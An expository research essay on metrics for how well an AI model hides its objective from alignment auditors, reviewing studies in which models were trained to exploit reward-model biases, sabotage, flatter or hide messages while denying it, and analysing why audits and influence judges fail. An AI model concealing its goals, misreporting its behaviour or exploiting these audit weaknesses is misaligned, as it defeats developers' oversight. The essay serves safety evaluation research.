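# Measuring how well an AI conceals its objective: anonymity within a set of candidates

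## Hidden objectives and the candidates they hide among

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model that appears to behave well is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Unlike ordinary safety testing, which examines what a model does, an audit examines why. A model can do the right thing for the wrong reason, just as a corporate spy can be an excellent employee. Audits have become a regular part of AI development. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report that developers of the most advanced models increasingly rely on automated auditors before release, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

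An auditor usually has more than one explanation to consider. If a shopping assistant keeps recommending one brand, someone may have trained it to do so, the brand may make good products, or the model may have picked up the preference from its training text. How well the model seems to hide its goal depends partly on how many such explanations the auditor has to weigh and how believable they are. Privacy researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, since a person's anonymity depends on how many other people they could be mistaken for and who those people are.

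### What counts as a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues give a workable definition in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic. By their definition, a language model has an objective when its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many kinds of situations, including some not covered in its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

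The definition requires an objective to generalise. A model that puts chocolate in recipes because training rewarded chocolate has only a habit, but it would have an objective if it took up any new behaviour once it learned that its graders liked that behaviour. The network does not have to store the goal as a goal, and a model can have several objectives at once, even conflicting ones.

### The 2025 auditing game

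Researchers need to know a model's actual goal to grade an audit of it, so they build models with a goal they chose. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Marks and colleagues chose a goal related to how chatbots learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, a second AI called the reward model learns to imitate human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. A chatbot could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong, and lower scores to answers that send people to a doctor. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on about 520,000 synthetic documents that presented the biases as the findings of an Oxford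 study. This taught the model about the biases, but it hardly exploited them. Further training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52.

The other five tested whether the model had an objective or only 47 habits. No stage of training targeted them, yet the model exploited them 45% of the time when it had the chance, up from 17% for the original Haiku. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, argues that the best explanation for this spread is the model's belief that reward models score all 52 behaviours highly, because nothing else links them.

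Partway through the further training, when the rate for those five had reached 34%, the model still discussed the biases fairly freely. For the last phase, the researchers therefore added interrogation prompts written by another AI and penalised answers that mentioned the biases. During that phase, the share of answers to such prompts that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%, while the rate for the five rose to its final 45%.

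Four teams who knew none of this then audited the model. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To pass, a team had to explain this habit as the exploitation of reward-model biases and list more than 90% of the 52 biases.

All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data passed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features a person can interpret. A sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours activated a feature that led the researcher to the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the general training corpus the team had received. Another team with the same kind of tool needed 31 researcher-hours, and the third, which agreed not to use autoencoders, needed ten. The third team wrote the opening words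 of the model's answers as confessions, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team then completed the task by searching the training data.

The remaining team had no training data and could only send the model messages and read its replies. After more than 70 researcher-hours, the team had found less than 15% of the behaviours and no correct explanation for them.

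Four teams is a small sample, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. A researcher who tried a prototype of the game beforehand, with full access, failed after nine hours. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, since the training documents spelled out the answer. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary text search on the training data, without using the model. They searched with the sentence that had worked so quickly, and one of the synthetic documents was the twentieth result.

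Their explanation of the one failure matters most for measuring concealment. They had the impression that, without the training data, the team had a "very large" space of hypotheses to search. The team could not exclude the mundane possibility that someone had trained each quirk into the model directly, which a look at the data would often have ruled out. Yet someone who could only question the model could still have found the clues, because the team without autoencoders had elicited the Oxford study that way. A verdict of "not found" therefore doesn't show whether the model hid its objective well or the auditors simply had too many other objectives to consider.

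Later work has added more test cases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the 2025 model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models around 14 hidden behaviours. Studies of this kind report how often auditors name the right answer, but none appears to report how many wrong answers the auditors still thought possible when they stopped.

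### Anonymity within a set

A report on how well an AI conceals its objective needs a definition of anonymity, and privacy research has a standard one. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) describe a communication network in which an attacker sees some of the traffic and wants to know who sent a particular message. They define a subject as anonymous when it is "not identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set". The set contains everyone who might have sent the message. Rochet and Pereira (2016), in *Waterfilling*, a study of the anonymity network Tor, describe these definitions as the general consensus in the field.

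Taken literally, the definition makes anonymity all or nothing, so Pfitzmann and Hansen add a version in which the attacker "cannot sufficiently identify" the subject. "Sufficiently" allows for degrees of anonymity and for a threshold that suits the purpose. Both versions are relative to the attacker, because the list of possible senders depends on what the attacker knows. For example, the police may know who wrote a letter when the neighbours don't.

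Pfitzmann and Hansen say their vocabulary also fits other settings, such as an online shop and its customers. They did not have AI audits in mind, so applying their definition to them is an argument by analogy. The parts correspond as follows.

| In a communication network | In an audit |
|---|---|
| The person who sent the message | The true objective, which the model actually has |
| The other possible senders | Decoys, the candidates that the model does not have |
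| The anonymity set | The candidate set, from which the auditor must choose |
| The attacker | The auditor, a person or an AI agent |
| Observed traffic | Transcripts, the model's internal activity and, with enough access, its training data |
| The attacker's knowledge before and after observing | The auditor's probabilities before and after examining the model |

Much of the anonymity framework fits hidden objectives well. In the 2025 game, four groups of auditors examined the same model, and its objective stayed anonymous to one group but not to the other three. How well the model hid its objective therefore depends on who was auditing it and what access they had.

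Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish the anonymity a system gives all its users together from the anonymity of one individual, and they warn that a system can score well on the first while a few "likely suspects" remain exposed. By analogy, an audit concerns the anonymity of one individual, the true objective, and making the decoys hard to tell from one another does not hide it.

### Where people and objectives differ

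The analogy is weakest in how candidates are counted. A network with a hundred users has a hundred possible senders, whoever counts them. But objectives are descriptions, so their number depends on how finely the auditor divides them. Without any change in the model, an auditor can add a candidate by splitting "favours vendor V" into "favours V's headphones" and "favours V's laptops", or remove one by merging two descriptions into a broader one.

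In the 2025 game, an auditor who wrote that the model puts chocolate in recipes and ends poems with a verse about the poem would have described its behaviour correctly but missed its objective, because the graders had framed the objective one level above these behaviours. Marks and colleagues also point out that another model could show the same 52 behaviours for some other reason. Two different candidate objectives may therefore both fit everything the auditor has seen.

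The true objective may also be missing from the auditor's list, because no one can write down every goal a model might have. The operator of a network, by contrast, can in principle name everyone connected to it. The auditor's list can grow during the audit if the auditor thinks of a new explanation. In Pfitzmann and Hansen's setting, the attacker forgets nothing, so the list of suspects can only stay the same or shrink. Each message in their setting also has one sender, whereas a model can have several objectives at once.

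A last difference is that the model may lie. According to Pfitzmann and Hansen, watching the traffic normally cannot make a subject more anonymous, because correct information can only help to identify someone. They make an exception for false information, which can leave an attacker less certain than before. This exception is a side case in network privacy but may be the usual case in an audit, since the model itself answers the auditor's questions and may have learned to answer them misleadingly. Anthropic describes how its model, asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, would reply vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. An auditor who believed such replies could end up further from the truth than at the start, though the 2025 game did not measure this.

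### Before and after the audit

Before observing the model, an auditor finds some candidates more believable than others. The prior expresses those opinions as probabilities that add up to one over the candidate set. The auditor then questions the model, reads transcripts and perhaps inspects its internal activity, and shifts probability towards the candidates that make those observations more likely. The resulting probabilities are the posterior. Pfitzmann and Hansen use the term "anonymity delta" for the difference between the subject's anonymity before and after the observations.

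This describes an auditor's state of mind, which auditors seldom write down. For example, the teams in the 2025 game submitted an explanation and a list of behaviours, but no probabilities.

Measuring what examining the model contributed requires comparing the auditor with a blind guesser, a person who receives the candidate set but never sees the model and guesses from plausibility alone. A blind guesser can do surprisingly well. If told that a shopping assistant secretly favours either a large retailer or the restoration of the Habsburg monarchy, almost anyone would pick the retailer. An auditor who gives the same answer after a week of work has not shown that the model revealed anything about its objective.

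The text search in the 2025 game was close to a blind guesser, except that it had the training data. Marks and colleagues had first interpreted the 90-minute success as extracting hidden knowledge from the model, but they became somewhat less confident when a search without the model found the same kind of document. They then found other starting points, such as a transcript in which the model slips chocolate into a recipe, from which the autoencoder still led to the biases and the text search usually did not. They needed the comparison with text search to tell which of their results depended on the model.

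### An example with eight candidates

Suppose an assistant helps people shop and write code. It has one hidden objective, which the auditor knows is one of the eight in this table. The true objective is A. The right-hand column gives the auditor's posterior probability for each objective.

| Candidate | Objective | Probability after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | Favour vendor V | 1/2 |
| B | Favour V's parent group | 1/4 |
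| C | Steer customers towards dearer products | 1/8 |
| D | Lengthen conversations | 1/16 |
| E | Flatter the user | 1/64 |
| F | Favour a political party | 1/64 |
| G | Weaken the code it writes | 1/64 |
| H | Discourage the use of rival assistants | 1/64 |

The case is invented, but several of the candidates have counterparts in published work. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) includes experiments on models that promoted a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours including flattery, self-promotion and secret geopolitical loyalties.

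An auditor could arrive at numbers like these after seeing the assistant recommend V's products a little more often than their quality warrants and deny any preference when asked. Favouring V explains this pattern best. Favouring the parent group explains it less well, because the assistant doesn't over-recommend the group's other brands. V's products cost more than average, so the assistant could still be promoting more expensive products in general. Its long product comparisons slightly support D. The auditor has seen almost no evidence for E, F, G or H, but hasn't seen enough to rule them out.

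How much the auditor learned from the model depends on the prior as well as the posterior. If the auditor began by giving each candidate a probability of 1/8, the observations must have been twice as probable under A as under B, and 32 times as probable under A as under E, so the model provided substantial evidence. If the auditor instead began with the probabilities in the table, believing that shopping assistants are more likely to serve a vendor than a party, the audit changed nothing, and A's probability of 1/2 came entirely from the prior. Even for a given posterior, the auditor's remaining uncertainty has no single value, because there are several ways to measure it and they may disagree.

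## How many candidates the auditor chooses among

The success rate of an audit depends on how well the objective is hidden, how skilled the auditor is, and how easy the answer format makes it to guess correctly. An auditor who picks one of two options will be right half the time by chance, while one who has to describe an unknown goal in a written report will almost never guess it.

### Answer formats in current audits

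*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested auditing with two candidates, the fewest possible. One team trained two nearly identical models, one of them with an undesired behaviour, and a second team had to identify the compromised one. In the first round the models were image classifiers, and the compromised model labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The second team found the right model between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. Random guessing would average 50%, so several of these results are hard to distinguish from luck. Comparing the models' internal features gave the correct answer for 9 of 15 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well 30% of the time. Tracing which pixels a classifier relies on gave the correct answer for 11 of 15, which guessing would match or beat 6% of the time.

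The most accurate method altered images slightly to mislead the classifiers, then compared how poorly each one performed. It scored 82%, and 100% after a hint let the team focus on trucks. Even then the team could not reconstruct the red triangle, so an auditor can choose correctly between two models without learning what is wrong with either. In the later rounds, which used language models, the study mostly describes what each method found and reports no accuracy figures.

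Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. A smaller model then played the auditor, in one of three formats:

- The target knows the user's gender, and the auditor answers "male" or "female".
- The target gives hints about a secret word, and the auditor has one guess at the word.
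- The target follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, such as an instruction to reply in Polish. The auditor has five guesses at the instruction. GPT-4 rates each guess for similarity in meaning, and only the best one counts.

The researchers also told the auditor what kind of secret to expect, which makes guessing easier in all three.

Two techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on both the genders and the instructions. In one, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's reply, such as "My secret is", as a team in the 2025 game did. In the other, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. For the genders, 90% is 40 points better than blind guessing. Nobody measured how often blind guessing would succeed on the instructions, but the rate is presumably much less than 50%, so reaching 90% required the auditor to get more information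 out of the model.

Some audits ask which models in a group are compromised. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. Five models can be divided into saboteurs and benign models in 32 ways, so a random guess among these would get all five right about 3% of the time. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, though, so the result doesn't show how well a model can hide its objective.

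The format can also vary within one project. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three AI agents. The first played the 2025 auditing game and won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. The second received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looked for any concerning behaviour and found seven of the ten that the researchers had planted, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Because the tasks differ, the 88% and 42% rates don't show that the second agent is twice as good at auditing as the first.

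Even the rise from 13% to 42% partly reflects the number of attempts. If four independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds, although someone would still have to recognise which one was right. Anthropic also cautions that it developed the first agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated both figures.

### AuditBench

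AuditBench, a set of 56 models, has an even more generous format that lets the auditor give up to ten different answers. Each model is based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is producing synthetic data.

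Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. Separately, they used 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The makers of the 2025 game had taught their model about biases in a similar way.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when questioned. The researchers therefore had another AI extract confessions with adversarial prompts, then rewrite them as answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. They trained half of the final models only to imitate the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession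 produced 56 models. All 56 still showed their implanted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report how often the models confessed on prompts not used in training. Before KTO training against confession, models trained on conversations confessed about 9% of the time, and models trained on documents about 51%. Afterward, the rates were about 1% and 2%. The last two figures probably describe an earlier version of the models, because the team found that about 11% of its KTO training examples contained a user's message where the assistant's reply belonged, and it retrained the affected models.

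The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target until it has produced 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the predictions with the true behaviour and records a success if any of them describes it. Wrong predictions are not penalised, and the agent's instructions encourage it to keep less certain predictions. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

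With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many fragments of text for the target to continue as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. Similar tools that generate users' messages or the openings of replies reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the three techniques did no better than chat, and the agent never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools for inspecting the target's internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best tool. One of them, which pushes that activity towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because targets began reporting faults they did not have.

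All these runs used the same answer format, so comparisons within AuditBench are informative. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on conversations and then with KTO. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted clinical biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor who could only question it succeeded (correlation 0.79).

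The large number of possible hypotheses still limited the agent. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one among so many. Some of their models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into the code. In these models, one tool detected internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents did not make the connection and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

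### What a blind guesser would score

Suppose someone has read the list of AuditBench's 14 behaviours and submits the same ten for every model. Each behaviour belongs to four models, so this person would be right about 40 of the 56, or 71%, without sending a message to any of them. With the best tool, the agent scored 58.0%. The comparison is unfair to the agent, which never saw the list and had to come up with the behaviours itself. But it shows that a 58% success rate could be excellent or worse than guessing, depending on which candidates the auditor started with. The number of guesses matters too, since the person with the list would score only 7% with one guess instead of ten.

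The same calculation is possible for some of the other studies. Cywiński and colleagues used three secret words and tested 20 encoded instructions, so someone who knew them could guess correctly at least 33% of the time for the words and 25% for the instructions.

| Study | What the auditor submits | What a blind guesser scores |
|---|---|---|
| Balappanawar and colleagues | One of two models | 50% |
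| Cywiński and colleagues, gender | One of two genders | 50% |
| Cywiński and colleagues, word | One word | 33% with the list of three words |
| Cywiński and colleagues, instruction | Five instructions | At least 25% with the list of 20 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A verdict on each of five models | 3%, or 10% knowing that three are saboteurs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Up to ten descriptions | 71% with the list of 14 |
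| Anthropic, investigator agent | An account of one hidden goal | Unknown, presumably near zero |

Someone without the lists would do worse, but how much worse is unknown. Flattery and self-promotion are obvious things to suspect in a chatbot, so ten sensible guesses might well include the right answer for several of the AuditBench models. It would be easy to measure this by asking the auditing agent for ten predictions before it sees the target.

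### How accuracy falls as candidates are added

A simple model shows what happens to the same auditor as the candidate set grows. Suppose the auditor gives every candidate a score for how well it fits the evidence, and names the one with the highest score. Let q be the probability that a given decoy outscores the true objective. With two candidates there is one decoy, so the auditor is right with probability 1 − q. With k candidates there are k − 1 decoys, and the auditor is right only if none of them outscores the true objective. If the decoys succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability of this is

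accuracy = (1 − q)^(k − 1).

For q = 0.05, accuracy falls from 95% with two candidates to 38% with 20 and 0.6% with 100, even though the auditor's ability to tell the true objective from a decoy and the model's ability to hide it stay the same.

Unlike this steady auditor, a patchy one identifies the objective perfectly in half of the models but learns nothing from the other half and has to guess. This auditor's accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2k).

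| Candidates | Steady auditor | Patchy auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 8 | 70% | 56% |
| 13 | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| 14 | 51% | 54% |
| 20 | 38% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50.5% |

The steady auditor is clearly better with two candidates but does very badly with 100. The ranking reverses between 13 and 14 candidates, which happens to be about the length of AuditBench's list of behaviours. Two research groups could therefore test the same two auditors on the same models and disagree about which is better because their candidate sets differ in size.

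The problem remains after adjusting for blind guessing. A common adjustment rescales scores so that guessing gets 0% and perfection gets 100%. The patchy auditor then scores 50% for every size of set, which is a fair description. But the steady auditor still falls from 90% with two candidates to 34% with 20, and to slightly below zero with 100. The adjustment also rescales both auditors' scores in the same way at any given size, so it cannot change which of them scores higher.

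In this model, the steady auditor rates the true objective above an individual decoy in 95% of comparisons but still scores below a guesser, because it always rates the true objective highly and almost never highest. About five of the 99 decoys will outscore the true objective. If the auditor could submit ten answers, as in AuditBench, the true objective would be among them 97% of the time, compared with 0.6% when it can submit only one.

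The formula's weak point is its assumption that q is the same for every model. Real audits are likely to be easy for some models and hard for others, and inserting the average q into the formula then underestimates accuracy. The patchy auditor is an extreme case. It never errs on half the models and errs half the time on the rest, so its average q is 25%, five times the steady auditor's. It is still more accurate than the steady auditor in large sets, because its errors are concentrated in models where it would have failed anyway. Under pure guessing, q also varies. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, and averaging the formula over that range gives exactly 1/k.

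AuditBench's results look uneven across behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found the models' concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but their habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. On one model, it found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. The agent never had to compare the true behaviour with a fixed set of decoys, so these runs do not yield values of q. They do suggest that no single value would describe the agent, and that its accuracy with two candidates would poorly predict its accuracy with 100.

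### Exposure

One way around the problem is to record how high the true objective came in the auditor's ranking, not just whether it came first. Privacy researchers use a similar measure. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied how far a language model gives away secrets from its training text, such as credit card numbers. They added an invented secret, which they call a canary, to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on the result. The canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". They then calculated how probable the canary was under the trained model, along with every other sentence that had the same wording but different digits, and the canary ranked first.

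The comparison with other numbers is needed because a high probability may mean either that the model memorised a phrase or that the phrase is natural English. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training text. Random digits are all equally natural, so if one number's probability stands out from the others, the model must have learned that number. In an audit, the comparison with a blind guesser serves the same purpose.

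Carlini and colleagues define the exposure of a canary as

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true one).

Nine random digits allow a billion candidates, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits. Each doubling of its rank lowers its exposure by one bit, so second place gives 29, fourth place 28, and last place zero. If the model had learned nothing, the canary would be equally likely to have any rank and its exposure would average 1.4 bits, so an exposure of one or two bits is no sign of a leak.

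Nobody appears to have applied exposure to hidden objectives, but it can be calculated the same way if the candidates are ranked by the auditor's posterior. In the shopping assistant example, favouring vendor V ranked first, which gives an exposure of 3 bits, the maximum for a set of eight. If the true objective had been D, lengthening conversations, it would have ranked fourth, with an exposure of 1 bit. A random ranking of eight gives 1.1 bits on average. The analogy is limited because Carlini and colleagues took their ranking directly from the network's own probabilities, and their network had not been trained to keep secrets. In an audit, exposure may be low because the model hides its objective well or because the auditor reasons badly.

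Exposure is a better measure than accuracy when there are many candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the steady auditor's accuracy drops to zero, but the average exposure settles at 4.3 bits, the value when one decoy in 20 outscores the true objective. In small sets, the number of candidates limits exposure. Even a perfect auditor can get at most 1 bit from choosing between two genders and 3.8 bits from choosing among 14 behaviours, so a perfect score on the gender test demonstrates less than a perfect score on the behaviour test.

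An average can still hide large differences between auditors. With 100 candidates, the steady auditor has an average exposure of 4.2 bits and the patchy one 4.0. But the steady auditor nearly always has the true objective on a shortlist of ten, while the patchy auditor names it for half the models and has no idea about the others. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know which kind of auditor had examined it, so the study has to publish the true objective's rank for each model.

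An exact rank requires scoring every candidate, which is slow for a billion numbers. Robohub's *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* describes a shortcut, which is to score a random sample of alternatives, fit a curve to the scores, and use the curve to estimate what share of all alternatives would beat the canary. In the experiment, the scores closely followed a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that leans to one side. The fitted curve gives an estimate even when the canary beats every alternative in the sample, whereas counting would show only that the canary ranks somewhere near the top.

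The shortcut worked well enough that Carlini and colleagues used their method to test Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. But the shortcut requires a procedure that can generate as many equivalent alternatives as needed. Such a procedure exists for random digits but not, as far as is known, for objectives, and no one seems to have checked whether an auditor's scores for objectives follow a regular curve.

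### Ranking against a sample of decoys

In practice, an audit can consider only a small selection of the objectives a model might have. Research on recommender systems has examined what goes wrong when a test ranks the right answer against a small selection of alternatives. A recommender ranks a catalogue of films or products for each user. To test it, researchers hold back an item the user liked and check how high the recommender ranks it. Ranking the whole catalogue takes time, so many studies have ranked the item against a random sample of, say, 100 others.

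*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* (Krichene and Rendle, 2021) gives a small example in which this puts systems in the wrong order. Three systems each rank five such items in a catalogue of 10,000. The measure is average precision, which here is one divided by the item's rank, averaged over the five items.

| System | Ranks of the five items | Score, full catalogue | Average score, 99 sampled alternatives |
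|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

System 3 is ten times as good as the others on the full catalogue, because it places one item second, but it comes last in the sampled test. Repeating the test would not change this ranking, because the scores in the right-hand column are already averages over 1,000 repetitions. The winner also depends on the sample size, with System 1 leading at 200 alternatives and System 3 at 500.

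This follows from the accuracy formula. An item at rank 100 has 99 others above it, about 1% of the catalogue. The chance that none of 99 randomly drawn alternatives comes from this 1% is 0.99 to the power of 99, or about 37%. So in more than a third of draws, an item at rank 100 appears to rank first. A sample that small can hardly distinguish rank 2 from rank 100, so System 3's one real success gives it almost no advantage.

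Krichene and Rendle propose a correction that scales the observed rank up to the size of the catalogue. If an item has rank s among itself and m sampled alternatives, and the catalogue contains n items, the estimate of its true rank is

1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m.

With 99 alternatives from a catalogue of 10,000, second place in the sample becomes an estimated rank of 102, and third place becomes 203. The estimate is right on average but very rough, because an item at rank 100 gets an estimate of 1 whenever the sample contains no better item. In tests on real film ratings, the uncorrected measures made the worst recommender look like the best. The corrected measures identified the right order more often, but varied more from sample to sample. Krichene and Rendle mainly advise avoiding sampling where possible.

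Sampling leaves one measure unchanged, the share of alternatives that rank below the right answer, which corresponds to 1 − q. According to the longer version of the paper, *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, every sensible measure orders systems in the same way as this one when the sample contains one alternative. An audit with one decoy is such a test and estimates only the average q, so it would rank the steady auditor above the patchy one however many candidates a real investigation involved.

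These results imply that a small candidate set can make a hidden objective look easier to identify than it is. Suppose an auditor would rank a quarter of all conceivable objectives above the true one. Against seven decoys drawn at random, the true objective would still come first 13% of the time. The correction is of little use here because it requires a complete catalogue of objectives and a random draw from it. Researchers who build test models could instead write a long list of objectives in advance and draw the decoys from it at random. The estimated rank would then apply only to that list, and it would mean little if most of the listed objectives were too implausible for any auditor to take seriously.

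## What the auditor is told beforehand

An auditor's candidate set depends partly on what the auditor knows before the audit begins. The AuditBench agent had to work out for itself what the hidden behaviour might be, whereas Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to expect. If a hint like that raises the success rate, the reason may be that the auditor has fewer hypotheses to consider, but the hint can also change which questions the auditor asks and how suspicious an ordinary answer looks. Two studies from 2026 kept the models fixed and varied the auditor's information, and both show a mixture of these effects.

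### One category, ten or none

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) defined ten categories of covert influence, including strategic vagueness, false claims of expertise, needless refusals, insecure code and hidden advertising. They set up two small open models to show one kind of influence on a chosen topic and to answer normally otherwise. One version promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars, and another changed the subject whenever someone asked about pizza. This produced about 4,000 question-answer pairs, half of which contained covert influence. They deliberately made the influence easy to see.

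An AI judge then read each question and answer and decided whether covert influence was present. The judge received a description of the one category to look for, definitions of all ten categories, or only general advice to watch for things like emotional appeals and unwarranted authority.

A judge can make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent answers that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of influenced answers that it lets through. Recall is the share of influenced answers that it catches, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain influence. The study's main score, F1, combines the last two:

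F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect judge has an F1 of 1. When half the answers contain influence, a judge that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67.

| Judge | Information given | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right category | 10% | 12% | 0.89 |
| | All ten | 29% | 9% | 0.83 |
| | None | 19% | 20% | 0.77 |
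| GPT-5.4 | The right category | 11% | 18% | 0.84 |
| | All ten | 21% | 18% | 0.78 |
| | None | 10% | 27% | 0.75 |
| o3 | The right category | 10% | 22% | 0.81 |
| | All ten | 13% | 33% | 0.71 |
| | None | 3% | 52% | 0.57 |

F1 falls at each step for all three judges, which are all OpenAI models. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that withholding the definitions cannot fully explain why judges do worse without a category, because supplying all ten definitions does not restore the original score.

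The scores fell because of different kinds of error. When GPT-4.1 had all ten definitions instead of one, it missed slightly fewer guilty answers but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. More false alarms were to be expected, since it could now wrongly match an innocent answer to any of ten definitions. If each definition had independently caused a false alarm 10% of the time, GPT-4.1 would have flagged 65% of innocent answers, far more than the 29% it did flag. Without any definitions, it raised fewer false alarms than with ten but missed more than twice as many guilty answers.

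Without the category, o3 mainly missed more. With no definitions, it missed more than half of the influenced answers but almost never flagged an innocent one. It classified 72% of answers correctly, but its F1 of 0.57 is below that of a judge that flags everything, because F1 doesn't count innocent answers correctly cleared. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with the right category and with none. Without a category, its false alarms rose from 15% to 66% and its misses fell from 7% to 2%. Some judges thus became more lenient and others more suspicious, so failing to think of the right hypothesis can't be the only problem.

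One category, strategic vagueness, accounts for most of the drop in GPT-4.1's average F1 between ten definitions and none. Its F1 in that category fell from 0.71 to 0.08, while its average over the other nine went from 0.85 to 0.84. The judge's general advice already included looking for vague and overly cautious phrasing, so GPT-4.1 probably detected the hedging but didn't classify it as a hidden intention without a definition.

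Telling a judge the right category could even make it perform worse. GPT-4.1 missed 32% of cases when asked specifically about hidden advertising, compared with 4% when given no category. It raised fewer false alarms with the specific question, but its F1 was still lower, at 0.75 against 0.84.

### When hidden influence is rare

In this test, half the answers contained influence. A real model with a hidden objective might act on it in only a small share of conversations, and then even a good judge's flags become unreliable. Srivastav and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. If π is the prevalence, the share of answers that contain influence, then

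precision = (true-positive rate × π) / (true-positive rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

For GPT-4.1 with the right category, the true-positive rate (recall) is 0.88 and the false-positive rate (false-alarm rate) is 0.10.

Suppose this judge reads 1,000 answers. If 500 contain influence, it catches 440 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 500, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 90%. If only 50 contain influence, it catches 44 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so its precision falls to about 32% even though its error rates are the same. At a prevalence of 1%, precision is about 8%.

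Prevalence can also change which level of information gives the higher F1, because false alarms lower F1 more when influence is rare. In the balanced test, GPT-4.1 had a higher F1 with all ten definitions than with none. At a prevalence of 5%, its average error rates imply an F1 of about 0.25 with all ten and 0.30 with none. o3 would score higher with no category than even with the right one. With the right category, it would catch 39 of the 50 influenced answers and raise about 95 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.42. With no category, it would catch only 24 but raise about 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.47. Whether the hint helped therefore depends on how common the behaviour is and on whether missing an influenced answer is worse than investigating an uninfluenced one.

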